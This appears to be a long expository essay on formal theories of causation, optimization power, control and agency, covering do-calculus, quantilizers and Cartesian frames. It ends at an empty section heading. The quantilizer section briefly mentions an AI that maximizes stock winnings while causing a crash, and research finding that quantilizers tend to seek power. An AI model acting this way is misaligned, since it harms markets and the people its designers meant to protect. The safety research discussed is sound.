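The formal theory of causation developed much more slowly. The geneticist Sewall Wright drew diagrams of causes in 1921, economists wrote causal equations in the 1940s, and by 1960 econometricians were representing an action by deleting an equation. The computer scientist Judea Pearl combined these ideas into one system with its own rules of inference. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) left open whether those rules were enough to derive every causal effect that the assumptions determine, and a theorem settled the question in 2006.

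### Graphs, models and interventions

In Pearl's opening example, farmers fumigate soil to kill eelworms, which damage oats. A researcher wants to know how much fumigation changes the oat yield. She can't run an experiment because the farmers insist on choosing which plots to treat. Their choice depends on last year's eelworms, which nobody counted and which also affect this year's crop. If she compares treated with untreated plots, she mixes the effect of the fumigant with the effect of the worms, a problem called confounding.

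A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it may affect directly, with no loops. The substantive assumptions lie in the missing arrows, because a missing arrow rules out a direct influence, while an arrow only allows for one. Pearl's graph has no arrow from the eelworms before treatment to the oat yield, because he assumes that they affect the oats only through the worms present later.

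A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, which determines its value from the variables with arrows into it and a random disturbance. Researchers can often work without knowing the equations. The intervention do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged, which removes the arrows into X from the graph. If an outdoor thermometer shows 30 degrees, the day is probably warm. If someone heats the thermometer to 30 degrees with a cigarette lighter, the weather doesn't change. So P(warm | reading = 30) is high, but P(warm | do(reading = 30)) is the ordinary probability of a warm day.

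*Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) uses aspirin to illustrate three levels of causal question. Association concerns how often people who took an aspirin wake up with a headache. Intervention concerns what will happen if I take one now. Counterfactuals concern whether I would still have my headache if I hadn't taken the aspirin I took.

Even a perfect experiment can leave a counterfactual question open. Suppose that in a large randomized trial, half of the patients who take a drug recover, and so do half of those who don't. This result fits a drug that does nothing for anyone, but it also fits one that cures everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and prevents everyone else from recovering.

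### The three rules

The rules of do-calculus depend on which paths in a graph can carry a correlation. A path is any chain of arrows, whichever way they point. Holding a variable fixed, for example by comparing only people of the same age, blocks a path that runs through it, unless the variable is a collider. A collider is a variable where two arrows on the path meet head to head, and it blocks the path until we hold it, or something it affects, fixed. For example, flat batteries and empty fuel tanks are unrelated among cars in general, but among cars that won't start, a car with a good battery is more likely to have an empty tank. A back-door path from X to Y is one that begins with an arrow into X. Such paths can make X and Y correlated even if X has no effect on Y.

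Pearl's three rules permit the following steps, where the arrows into X have already been removed because somebody has set X:

1. Ignore an observation. P(y | do(x), z) = P(y | do(x)) if X blocks every path between Z and Y.
2. Exchange an action for an observation. P(y | do(x), do(z)) = P(y | do(x), z) if X blocks every back-door path from Z to Y.
3. Ignore an action. P(y | do(x), do(z)) = P(y | do(x)) if X blocks every path between Z and Y that remains after we remove the arrows into Z as well.

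Other observed variables can appear in every term and help to block paths, though rule 3 then needs a small adjustment. The aim is to apply the rules until no "do" is left, because one can estimate the remaining probabilities without an experiment.

An effect is identifiable from a graph if any two models with that graph that give the observed variables the same nonzero probabilities also give the same effect. So one can prove that an effect is not identifiable by finding two such models that give different effects.

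Suppose we can observe only whether people smoke and whether they get lung cancer, and a hidden gene may cause both. In one model, half of the population has the gene, and exactly those people smoke. Smoking gives 90% of them cancer, and 10% of nonsmokers get it anyway. The second model is the same except that the gene causes the smokers' cancer and smoking is harmless. Both models produce the same data on smoking and cancer, so no amount of such data can tell them apart. But if nobody smoked, the cancer rate would fall from 50% to 10% in the first model and stay at 50% in the second.

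### The front-door formula

In one of Pearl's examples, measuring a third variable solves this problem. Let X be smoking, Z tar in the lungs and Y cancer. The graph has arrows from smoking to tar, from tar to cancer, and from the hidden gene to both smoking and cancer. It has no arrow from the gene to tar and none directly from smoking to cancer. The derivation has three steps.

1. The effect of smoking on tar. The only back-door path runs from smoking to the gene, on to cancer and back to tar, and cancer is a collider on it. So rule 2 gives P(z | do(x)) = P(z | x).
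2. The effect of tar on cancer. The back-door path runs through smoking and the gene, and holding smoking fixed blocks it. So we compare people with and without tar separately among smokers and nonsmokers, and average the two results by each group's share of the population: P(y | do(z)) = Σₓ′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′). This uses rule 2, and also rule 3, since setting tar does not change who smokes.
3. Putting them together. Smoking affects cancer only through tar, so rules 2 and 3 let us average the effect of tar over the amounts of tar that smoking produces.

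The result is the front-door formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σₓ′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′)

The formula does not include the gene. Suppose, for example, that half of a population smokes, and that tar is present in 90% of smokers and 10% of nonsmokers.

| Group | Share of population | Cancer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers with tar | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Smokers without tar | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Nonsmokers with tar | 0.05 | 0.3 |
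| Nonsmokers without tar | 0.45 | 0.1 |

The cancer rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.48 among smokers and 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.12 among nonsmokers, a difference of 0.36.

To find the causal effect of smoking, we first work out the effect of tar. If everyone had tar, the cancer rate would be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.4, and if nobody did, it would be 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2. If everyone smoked, 90% would have tar, and the rate would be 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.38. If nobody smoked, 10% would have tar, and the rate would be 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.22. So smoking raises the cancer rate by 0.16, less than half of the observed difference.

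The other 0.20 is the difference in cancer rates between smokers and nonsmokers with the same tar status in the table. In the graph, smoking affects cancer only through tar, so this difference must come from the gene. But suppose there is no such gene, and smoking also causes cancer in ways that don't involve tar. The whole 0.36 would then be the effect of smoking, and the table could be the same, so we cannot tell from the data which graph is right.

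### The completeness theorem

Pearl conjectured that his rules suffice to derive every identifiable effect, but left the question open in 1995. Huang and Valtorta (2006) proved the conjecture in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, and Shpitser and Pearl (2006) proved it independently in *Identification of Joint Interventional Distributions in Recursive Semi-Markovian Causal Models*. Huang and Valtorta also showed that rule 1 is redundant, because rule 2 followed by rule 3 can always replace it.

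Shpitser and Pearl's proof uses an algorithm that takes a graph and a causal question. The algorithm discards variables that have no influence on the outcome, sorts the rest into groups whose members are linked by hidden common causes, and tries to solve a smaller problem for each group. It either produces a formula or finds a pattern called a hedge, which consists of two such groups, one inside the other, with the intervened variables in the larger group but outside the smaller one. The simplest hedge occurs when a hidden gene affects both smoking and cancer and tar is not measured.

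Whenever there is a hedge, Shpitser and Pearl can construct two models that produce the same observations but different effects. All variables are 0 or 1. In the first model, each variable is 1 exactly when an odd number of its causes are 1. The second is the same, except that variables in the inner group do not depend on any causes outside it. An intervention outside the inner group therefore changes the outcome only in the first model.

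So if the rules cannot derive an effect, no other method can derive it from the same graph and data. Like Turing's theorem, this result covers methods that nobody has thought of. But a program can always determine whether a causal effect is identifiable, whereas no program can solve the halting problem. Pearl (2012) notes in *The Do-Calculus Revisited* that algorithms can find the formula for an identifiable effect in polynomial time, so the work does not grow exponentially with the size of the graph.

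The theorem assumes that we know nothing about the equations beyond the graph. Suppose a trial assigns a drug at random, but some patients don't take what they were assigned, for reasons that also affect their recovery. The graph alone does not identify the drug's effect. If we also assume that the drug changes everyone's outcome by the same amount, we can calculate the effect by dividing the difference in average outcomes between the two assigned groups by the difference in the share who took the drug. Economists call the random assignment an instrumental variable, and they often rely on such extra assumptions.

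### The dispute over practical use

Many applied researchers use a different framework, potential outcomes, associated with the statistician Donald Rubin. Each person has one outcome with the treatment and another without it, and the causal effect is the difference between them. Researchers can observe only one of the two. According to *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a survey of open problems in causal inference, this framework and structural equations are formally equivalent under some common assumptions. Weinberger (2022), in *Comparing Rubin and Pearl's causal modelling frameworks*, attributes the remaining differences to pragmatic choices about modelling, so the dispute is mostly about which framework helps researchers do good work.

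In *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019), the economist Guido Imbens gives several reasons why his field has made little use of graphs. He thinks finding a believable graph is much harder than checking identifiability. He adds two arrows to Pearl's eelworm graph, because birds might eat the oat seeds and fumigation might change the birds' food supply. Anyone can think of reasons for an arrow, but it is hard to convince an audience that one is absent. This matters because, as Pearl showed, adding an arrow can never make an unidentifiable effect identifiable.

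The front-door formula is a good test because it was the most striking new method to come from the graphs. Imbens lists the objections to the smoking example: the gene might affect tar, smoking might cause cancer in other ways, a dangerous workplace might cause both tar and cancer, and tar is hard to measure in living people. In *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Dana Mackenzie did not defend the example against such criticism and left the matter to cancer specialists. Imbens knew of no application in economics that explicitly used the method.

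In *The Paper of How*, Bellemare, Bloem and Wexler (2024) used the front-door method to test whether agreeing to share an Uber or Lyft ride makes passengers tip less. People who agree to share may simply be thriftier. But agreeing does not guarantee a shared ride, because that depends on whether another passenger is going the same way. Among passengers who agreed and travelled between the same places at about the same time, whether they ended up sharing was close to random, so it could play the role that tar plays in the smoking example. Bellemare and colleagues found that most of the difference in tips comes from who chooses to share. They also report that the only earlier published applications in social science were two by Glynn and Kashin, who acknowledged that the method's assumptions did not hold in their cases. One convincing application in almost thirty years is a modest record, though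 they suggest that there should be more wherever users make a choice and an algorithm then decides what happens to them.

Imbens also argues that graphs do not easily capture assumptions such as monotonicity. In the draft lottery, for example, monotonicity means that being drafted never makes anyone less likely to serve. This assumption lets economists calculate the effect of military service on those who served only because they were drafted. Pearl (2020), in *On Imbens's Comparison of Two Approaches to Empirical Economics*, replies that structural models can express monotonicity in the same notation as potential outcomes. He is right about that, but the completeness theorem covers only what follows from the graph alone, not what economists can calculate once they assume monotonicity.

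Pearl makes a much stronger case about control variables. Economists often adjust for these to make a comparison fair, and he argues that it is hard to tell good ones from bad ones without a graph. Adjusting for a collider, for example, can create a correlation where there was none. Pearl concedes "much truth" in the complaint that empirical examples are missing, but blames the shortage on economists' rejection of graphs. The shortage could be either a cause or a result of that rejection, so it does not settle much.

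### Why causation is the closest precedent for agency

The theory of causation resembles current work on agency more than Turing's and Shannon's theories do. Its central concept was controversial, and to some extent still is. Pearl, citing Rubin, has complained that leading statisticians dismissed causal graphs as "non-scientific ad-hockery". Andrew Gelman (2019), in a review of *The Book of Why*, liked its division of labour between qualitative and quantitative models but doubted that the do-operator makes sense as a general construct. The definitions also came well before the best theorem. In 2000, do-calculus consisted of three rules, a few worked examples and an unproved conjecture, and some formal concepts of agency are in roughly that state today.

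Finally, the theorem holds only relative to a graph that someone must supply. Theorems about agents usually have a similar condition, because someone must first decide what counts as the agent, its actions and its environment. One family of definitions of agents uses interventions on causal graphs.

People who study causes have an independent check that people who study agency lack. A randomized experiment measures a treatment's effect without do-calculus, so researchers can compare its result with one derived using do-calculus. When Glynn and Kashin used front-door methods to estimate the effects of job training and early voting, their results were close to existing experimental estimates, though not identical. There is no experiment that would settle whether a thermostat is an agent under every definition of agency.

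### Causation and the four questions

The theory settled, in general form, the old question of when we can learn what an action will do without trying it. Like Shannon's question, this one became precise only with the definitions. The theory did not settle the most famous particular case, since doctors had accepted that smoking causes lung cancer decades before 1995.

If we accept the causal graph, the formal theory of causes has results on limits and exact conditions about as strong as those of the theories of computation and information. The hedge condition, for example, covers every graph without loops, with any set of variables to act on and any set of outcomes.

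The theory also gives a procedure for deriving causal effects. *Identifying Causal Effects with the R Package causaleffect* (Tikka and Karvanen, 2018) describes software that does this, and researchers are still studying the underlying algorithm, for example in *On the trajectories of the ID algorithm* (2026). But the procedure starts from a graph, and observational data usually cannot confirm all of the graph's assumptions. It also treats the probabilities as known, so estimating them from a limited sample is a separate problem.

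Outside computer science, the theory has had its greatest success in epidemiology, where, as Pearl writes in his reply to Imbens, graphs have become a second language for scholars and field workers. Physicists have also taken an interest. *Quantum Causal Models* (2019) includes the rules and the completeness result in its treatment of causal relations between quantum systems. Economists have mostly not used the theory, but they can be slow to adopt methods they later find indispensable. Imbens gives the example of the regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cutoff, such as the pass mark for a scholarship. Psychologists developed it in the early 1960s, and economists hardly noticed it until the early 2000s.

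## Measures of optimization power

Information theory measures the information in a message by how improbable the message was. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed measuring goal pursuit the same way. A process that pursues a goal well produces results that chance would rarely produce, and the less likely the result was by chance, the more powerful the process.

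### Yudkowsky's bits

To use the measure, we need a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best, and a baseline, which gives each outcome a probability in the absence of any optimization. In the simplest case the baseline treats all outcomes as equally likely. The optimization power of an outcome x, in bits, is

OP(x) = log₂ (1 / P(an outcome at least as good as x)),

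where P is the baseline probability.

Suppose a delivery driver can choose among 1,024 routes and picks the quickest. Only 1/1024 of the routes are at least as good, so the choice scores 10 bits. The second-quickest route would score 9 bits and the slowest 0. If someone then adds another 1,024 routes to the map, all of them absurdly long detours, and the driver takes the same route as before, the choice scores 11 bits because the route is now the best of 2,048.

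So the score depends on the baseline, and there is often no obvious one. In the earlier example, a mouse tries to reach cheese at the far end of a three-cell corridor in two moves. Reaching the cheese scores 1.6 bits if the baseline treats the three cells as equally likely, and 2.3 bits if the baseline is a mouse that picks its direction by coin flips, which gets there about 20% of the time. The score is infinite if the baseline is a mouse that stays where it is, because that mouse never reaches the cheese.

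We also have to know the goal. If we flip a coin 30 times, whatever sequence results scores 30 bits if we suppose a mind wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky answers that attributing a goal to something is worthwhile only if it shortens our total description of what we observe. Specifying the sequence as a goal takes 30 bits, the same as writing it down, so we gain nothing. But if a driver gets to the airport every week by a different route, depending on traffic, one short goal lets us predict all the arrivals.

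Even if we agree on the goal and the baseline, a high score may not be evidence of an optimizer. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compared the score to a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If any optimizer that might be present would score at least 100 bits, then a score of 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries.

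### Counting the size of the gain

The score uses only the ranking of outcomes, so the driver's choice gets 10 bits whether the quickest route saves a second or an hour. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) looked for a measure that takes the size of the gain into account. They started from utilities, numbers that represent how strongly an agent prefers some outcomes to others. The zero point and unit of these numbers are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, so a good measure should stay the same if we add a constant to every utility or multiply them all by the same positive number.

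One of their attempts measures utility from the worst outcome upwards and takes the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Suppose three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 2. The best one provides two thirds of the total, so achieving it scores 0.58 bits. Now add a fourth outcome that is worth minus a million and never happens. Measured from this new worst outcome, the other three are worth almost the same, so the best one provides only about a third of the total and scores 1.58 bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel rejected the measure because of this sensitivity to the worst outcome. Adding a terrible outcome that never happens pushes the score towards Yudkowsky's original score, which ignores the size of the gain, and not towards zero as they expected.

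They also considered John Wentworth's idea of translating utilities into probabilities so that maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing description length. The translation is exact, but the difference in bits between two actions equals the difference in their expected utilities, so doubling all the utilities doubles the difference in bits.

They later proved a result that helps explain these failures. Suppose a measure varies smoothly, does not depend on the zero point or unit of utility, rises with expected utility, and is zero when expected utility stays at its baseline level. Suppose also that a gamble's score is the average of the scores of its possible outcomes. Then the measure must be expected utility, with some choice of zero point and unit. Unlike Shannon's conditions on a measure of uncertainty, these do not lead to a new quantity. Scott Garrabrant's proposal avoids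 this result by dropping the condition about averages. It measures the smallest change to the baseline probabilities that would raise expected utility by as much.

Alex Altair argued in the comments that an optimizer needs only a ranking of outcomes. An agent choosing between a 70% chance of a good outcome and a 60% chance of a better one must also know how much better the second outcome is. Natural selection involves no such comparison, but it still moves populations up a ranking. On this view, the measure is complete, but it measures something more basic than agency. Altair takes the baseline to be what we would expect if we believed that no optimizer was present. Another commenter replied that working out this baseline is "the entire problem". It is easier to get a taco in Berkeley than in a desert, and a good baseline would have to reflect that.

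### Flint's optimizing systems

*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) starts from physical behaviour instead of preferences. It defines an optimizing system as a physical process that moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much broader set, called its basin, even if something disturbs it on the way. A ball in a bowl fits the definition, unlike a ball on a level table, because it settles at the bottom wherever we release it and rolls back if we nudge it. The mouse fits too, if it heads for the cheese again after we pick it up and move it.

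Flint's definition takes reliability into account, unlike Yudkowsky's score for a single outcome. An archer who hits the bullseye once by luck scores as many bits as an expert, but only the expert would still hit it if the wind changed. Flint's definition also lets us infer the target from a system's behaviour, without knowing anyone's preferences. But it sets no threshold for how small the target must be compared with the basin, and comparing their sizes requires a way to weigh configurations, which is the baseline problem again. It also counts the ball in the bowl as an optimizing system, so it covers far more than agents.

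Altair's research group, Dovetail, uses a definition closer to Yudkowsky's. Its wiki page *Order-theoretic optimization* starts from an ordering of a system's states, which need not reflect anyone's preferences. But another of its pages, *Defining optimization*, lists finding a formal definition among the group's core research problems. The page also notes that a definition might settle in principle whether a system is optimizing without giving a practical way to find out, so the group is also looking for workable tests.

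### How much a controller has to know

Theorems about bits of this general kind exist, but most come from control theory. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd studied how far a controller can reduce the entropy of a system, or in other words make its state more predictable. An open-loop controller acts without measuring the system, like a hand brake. A closed-loop controller, such as a thermostat, measures first. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that a closed-loop controller's advantage is limited by the information it gathers. Let X be the state of the system before the controller acts, X′ the state afterwards, and C the state of the controller, which depends on its measurement. Then

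H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

I(X;C) is the mutual information between the system and the controller. ΔH_open is the most entropy that any available action could remove without a measurement.

The proof starts with the controller's uncertainty about the system after the measurement, which is H(X|C) on average. The controller's action can remove at most ΔH_open of this, so at least H(X|C) − ΔH_open remains. Someone who has not seen the measurement is at least as uncertain about the new state as the controller, so H(X′) is at least this large. The entropy reduction H(X) − H(X′) is therefore at most H(X) − H(X|C) + ΔH_open. This is the bound, because H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information.

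Suppose a bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the controller can either leave it alone or flip it. Without looking, it cannot make the bit more predictable. If it has a sensor that is wrong 11% of the time, it receives 0.5 bits of information. If it flips the bit whenever the sensor reads 1, the bit will be 0 with probability 0.89, which leaves 0.5 bits of entropy. The controller has then removed 0.5 bits of entropy, the most the bound allows.

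Whether we reach the bound can depend on how we use the measurement. Suppose an object's distance from its target has a variance of 1, and we measure this distance with noise that also has a variance of 1. If we move the object by the full measured distance, its remaining error is the measurement noise, so the variance is still 1. If we move it by half the measured distance, the variance falls to 1/2 and the entropy by 0.5 bits, which is again the maximum. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2004) derives the right fraction for any amount of noise, though estimation theory already contained the same rule.

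In the same paper they simulated a chaotic system under a standard feedback method, using about 10,000 trajectories. In one case small errors grew by a factor of 1.7 per step on average, so keeping the system within a given interval required a sensor accurate to within 58% of the interval's width. The controller came close to the theoretical limit with a sensor that rounded its readings, but did noticeably worse with one that added random noise.

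Touchette and Lloyd summarized the 2000 theorem as showing that each bit of information allows at most one bit of entropy reduction beyond what is possible without it. As the 2004 paper makes explicit, that baseline, ΔH_open, is a maximum over all starting distributions, so for a particular starting distribution a bit of information can add much more than one bit of entropy reduction. Suppose a cabinet contains 1,000 switches in random positions, and entering the right 10-bit code on a keypad turns them all off. A controller that gets one try and has to guess succeeds once in 1,024 times and removes just under 1 bit of entropy. A controller that knows the code removes 1,000 bits, so 10 bits of information add about 999. The theorem still holds because the possible starting distributions include one in which the code is the one the controller enters, and there it can remove 1,000 bits without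 measuring anything. The bound in this case is therefore 1,010 bits, and no controller can reach it.

The theorem also limits optimization power in some cases. Suppose a system is equally likely to be in any of its states, and a controller always moves it into the best 1/1024 of them. Every result scores at least 10 bits relative to the starting distribution, and the entropy falls by at least 10 bits. If the available actions cannot reduce entropy by themselves, the controller must have gathered at least 10 bits of information. But the theorem does not involve preferences, and a controller that always moves the system into the worst 1/1024 of its states removes just as much entropy. Touchette and Lloyd describe limiting entropy as only a prerequisite for control.

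### Minimum information rates

Control engineers already had a similar limit for unstable systems, the data rate theorem. For example, if a system's errors double every second unless corrected, a controller needs at least one bit per second to keep it stable. But the theorem gives only a threshold for stability, and no useful bound for systems that are stable on their own.

Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, proved a more general limit. To keep a system in a given steady state, a controller must receive information at least as fast as the system's entropy would start to rise if the controller were switched off. Suppose a bit flips at random once a second on average, and we want it to be 0 for 70% of the time. Then the controller must receive at least 0.49 bits of information per second.

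Leighton and colleagues also showed how to reach the limit in a broad class of cases, by imitating the system's own random changes run backwards in time. In the example, the controller then sometimes flips the bit from 0 to 1, the wrong direction. A controller that never does this needs more information for the same 70%. When the system's random changes depend on its current state, the limit may be out of reach, though the same method often comes close. Shannon's theorem is stronger because it has no such exceptions.

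Few people have designed controllers to meet such limits, but Leighton and colleagues give two reasons to think it would help. They simulated a device that holds a tiny bead in a laser trap and uses measurements of its random motion to raise it against gravity. A controller based on their method extracted far more energy than the one experimenters had used. They also modelled bacteria that swim towards food while gathering perhaps a hundredth of a bit per second and sensing only whether conditions are improving. At such low rates, the best these bacteria can do is reverse direction at moments that depend on what they sense. *Vibrio cholerae* swims this way, while *E. coli* tumbles into a new random direction, which performs worse in the model. The theory therefore suggests which strategies evolution might favour, though a match with one species does not show that selection for efficient use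 of information produced its strategy.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used a baseline to limit optimization instead of measuring it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of an AI system that maximizes its winnings on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A maximizer looks for the most extreme option, and extreme options are the most likely to have side effects its designers forgot to account for.

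Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, starts from a baseline distribution over actions, such as those a human might take. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best ones that together make up a fraction q of the baseline probability, and picks one at random in proportion to its baseline probability. It imitates the baseline when q is 1 and becomes a maximizer as q approaches 0.

The bound on harm takes one line to derive. Write γ(a) for the baseline probability of action a, and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Actions in the top fraction become 1/q times as likely as before and the others drop to zero, so Q(a) is never more than γ(a)/q. Let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which can be any number from zero upwards. Then

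Σₐ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σₐ (γ(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) Σₐ γ(a) c(a).

The expected harm is at most 1/q times the baseline's, and nobody needs to know what the harm is in order to guarantee this.

For example, suppose that one in 100,000 of the trading strategies a human might use would crash the market, and that these are also the most profitable. A maximizer is certain to pick one. A quantilizer with q = 1/100 picks one with probability 1/1,000, exactly 100 times the baseline, so the bound can be reached. With q = 1/100,000, it is also certain to pick one, so it is no safer than the maximizer.

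A quantilizer is also the best rule that gives this guarantee. A rule that never multiplies expected harm by more than 1/q, whatever the harm turns out to be, cannot make any action more than 1/q times as likely as in the baseline, since that action might be the only harmful one. The best rule within this limit is a quantilizer, which starts with the best action and raises each in turn to 1/q times its baseline probability until the probabilities add up to 1. This result is as exact as Shannon's, though much easier to prove.

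Quantilization also connects Yudkowsky's bits to a limit on harm. A quantilizer with q = 1/1024 picks only actions that score at least 10 bits among the possible actions, and the limit on harm is 2¹⁰ times the baseline. The bits add up over successive decisions. An agent that makes ten decisions in a row with q = 1/2 can make a particular sequence of actions 1,024 times as likely as it is under the baseline, so it has to quantilize over whole plans to keep the limit at 2.

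A quantilizer's safety guarantee depends on how good its baseline distribution is. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant explain the appeal of quantilizers in *Embedded Agency* (2019) by comparing actions to a big heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. We can safely pick an apple at random without inspecting any. But they ask where we would get a distribution we can trust. Safety also conflicts with usefulness. If humans would hit on a good enough plan only one time in a billion, finding one reliably requires a q of about one in a billion, and the limit on harm is then a billion times the baseline's harm.

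*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives a similar reason for not pursuing such methods. It cites Taylor's work but predicts that limiting optimization across the board would make a system significantly less capable and would not be cost-effective. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) extends quantilizers to agents that learn from a reward signal that is sometimes wrong. The agent chooses at random among states whose observed reward is above a threshold, and how it could set this threshold itself is an open question. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers among the decision-makers it finds tend to seek power, so limiting expected harm does not remove every concern about them.

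Some developers use a method with a similar guarantee, though usually to get better answers rather than to limit harm. They have a language model write n answers and keep the one that a scoring program ranks highest. An answer can be kept only if the model writes it, and the chance that it appears in n attempts is at most n times the chance that it appears in one. So the expected harm is at most n times that of a single answer.

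### How useful the bits have been

Yudkowsky's measure has not settled any question that people asked before 2008. Touchette and Lloyd's bound has a better claim to have done so. Physicists had wondered since the nineteenth century how much James Clerk Maxwell's imaginary demon could gain by watching the molecules of a gas, and Leo Szilard had found much of the answer by 1929. But the theorem uses Shannon's entropy and mutual information, and would be just as useful if nobody had ever defined optimization power, so it is better evidence that definitions of information have been fruitful than that definitions of agency have. Taylor's bound does depend on a notion of limited optimization, but the problem it solves is recent.

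Both bounds cover whole classes of systems, and anyone who can sample from the baseline and rank the samples can run a quantilizer approximately. Yudkowsky accepted that we cannot calculate exact optimization power for most real problems, and offered the measure as a standard for judging practical methods. The missing baseline is a bigger obstacle than the calculation. A researcher must supply it, just as they must supply a causal graph before using do-calculus, but a causal graph represents claims about the world that experiments can sometimes show to be false. It is hard to think of an experiment that would show whether the absurd detours belong on the driver's map.

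The control bounds have had the most use in other fields. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) builds on Touchette and Lloyd's work and applies its own version of the theory to reducing drag in turbulent flow along a wall. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) describes related limits for physical systems under repeated feedback and for how well cells can control fluctuations in their numbers of molecules. Yudkowsky's measure and quantilizers have stayed mostly within AI safety.

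## Cartesian frames and factored sets

Yudkowsky's measure uses a ranking and a baseline to score a result in bits, but it assumes we know what did the optimizing. If a parcel arrives early, we could credit the driver, the driver and the navigation app together, or the whole delivery company. Markov decision processes also take the agent as given. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, wanted a formalism for drawing the line between agent and environment in several places and comparing the results. He proposed one in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), the first of a series of twelve posts.

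### Options, environments and worlds

A Cartesian frame consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that assigns a possible world a·e to each pair of options a and e. A small frame fits in a table with a row for each of the agent's options and a column for each of the environment's. Game theorists use similar tables, but with the players' payoffs in the cells. A frame represents only what the agent could do, so it contains no payoffs and does not specify how likely the columns are or which row the agent will pick. The name alludes to Descartes's separation of the soul from the physical world.

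In Garrabrant's main example, the agent chooses whether to carry an umbrella without knowing the weather.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Leave umbrella | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

A property of the world is a set of worlds. "The agent has an umbrella", for example, is the set of the two worlds in the top row. For any property S:

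- The agent can ensure S if some row lies entirely inside S.
- It can prevent S if some row lies entirely outside S.
- It controls S if it can do both.
- It observes S if, for any two options a and b, it also has an option that leads to the same world as a whenever the result is in S, and to the same world as b whenever it is not.

Under the last definition, an agent observes whether it rains, roughly, if it can follow any policy of the form "if it rains, do a, and otherwise do b".

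With four worlds, there are sixteen possible properties. The agent in the table controls two of them, having an umbrella and not having one. It observes only the two trivial properties, the one that holds in every world and the one that holds in none. It does not observe the rain because the table has no row for taking the umbrella only when it rains.

If we let the agent look outside first, it has four options.

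| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always take it | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Never take it | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Take it only if it rains | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Take it only if it is sunny | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

The agent now also controls whether its umbrella-carrying matches the weather, so it controls four properties. It observes rain and sun, besides the trivial properties. Nothing in the table supports treating taking an umbrella as a basic action and matching the weather as a policy built from such actions, though that is the natural reading. We could just as well treat "match the weather" and "mismatch the weather" as the basic choices.

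Garrabrant then adds a third column, in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born, so all four rows lead to the same world. The agent now controls nothing, because it cannot prevent any property that holds in the meteor world or ensure any that fails there. It can still ensure that either it has an umbrella or the meteor strikes. Oddly, it also observes whether the meteor strikes, because its choice makes no difference in that column, so any policy that depends on the meteor is equivalent to one it already has. Deleting the column, which Garrabrant calls assuming that there is no meteor, restores the agent's control.

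### Why control excludes observation

The first notable theorem about frames is that no property is both controllable and observable if the frame has at least one column. Suppose an agent controls S. Then it has an option a₁ that ensures S and an option a₀ that prevents it. If it also observed S, it would have an option a that gives the same world as a₀ whenever a's own result is in S, and the same world as a₁ whenever it is not. Take any column e. If a·e is in S, it is the same world as a₀·e, which is not in S. If a·e is not in S, it is the same world as a₁·e, which is in S. Both cases are contradictory, so the agent does not observe S.

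This resembles the halting argument, in which the program Q does the opposite of whatever H predicts. The same reasoning also proves the slightly stronger result that if an agent observes S, every column lies entirely inside or entirely outside S, so the agent's choice never affects whether S holds.

This result is mostly a consequence of the definition of observing rather than a discovery about agents. Ordinarily, someone observes something if they get information about it. Garrabrant's definition requires that the agent can respond to S in every possible way, including one that would make S false whenever it is true. That requirement rules out any property the agent can affect. The halting argument also depends on a definition, but people had good independent reasons to accept Turing's definition of a program, and they wanted to do what he proved impossible.

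The definition departs from the ordinary notion in other ways. An agent with only one option controls nothing and observes everything, because it has no two options to choose between. If we merge the agent and the environment of the first umbrella table into a single agent with four options, it controls all fourteen nontrivial properties and observes none of them. Garrabrant concedes that this is counterintuitive, but says the framework is about what an agent's choices can depend on. Observation is also all or nothing. If we delete the second table's row for taking the umbrella only if it is sunny, an option nobody would want, the agent can still carry an umbrella exactly when it rains, but it no longer counts as observing the rain.

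Someone who notices that a room is cold and turns on the heating seems to both observe and control the temperature. By the theorem, the property they observe and the property they control must be different, such as the temperature at noon and the temperature at one o'clock. Garrabrant took this as a hint that frames contain an arrow of time, with the things an agent observes coming before the things it controls.

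### Subagents and equivalent frames

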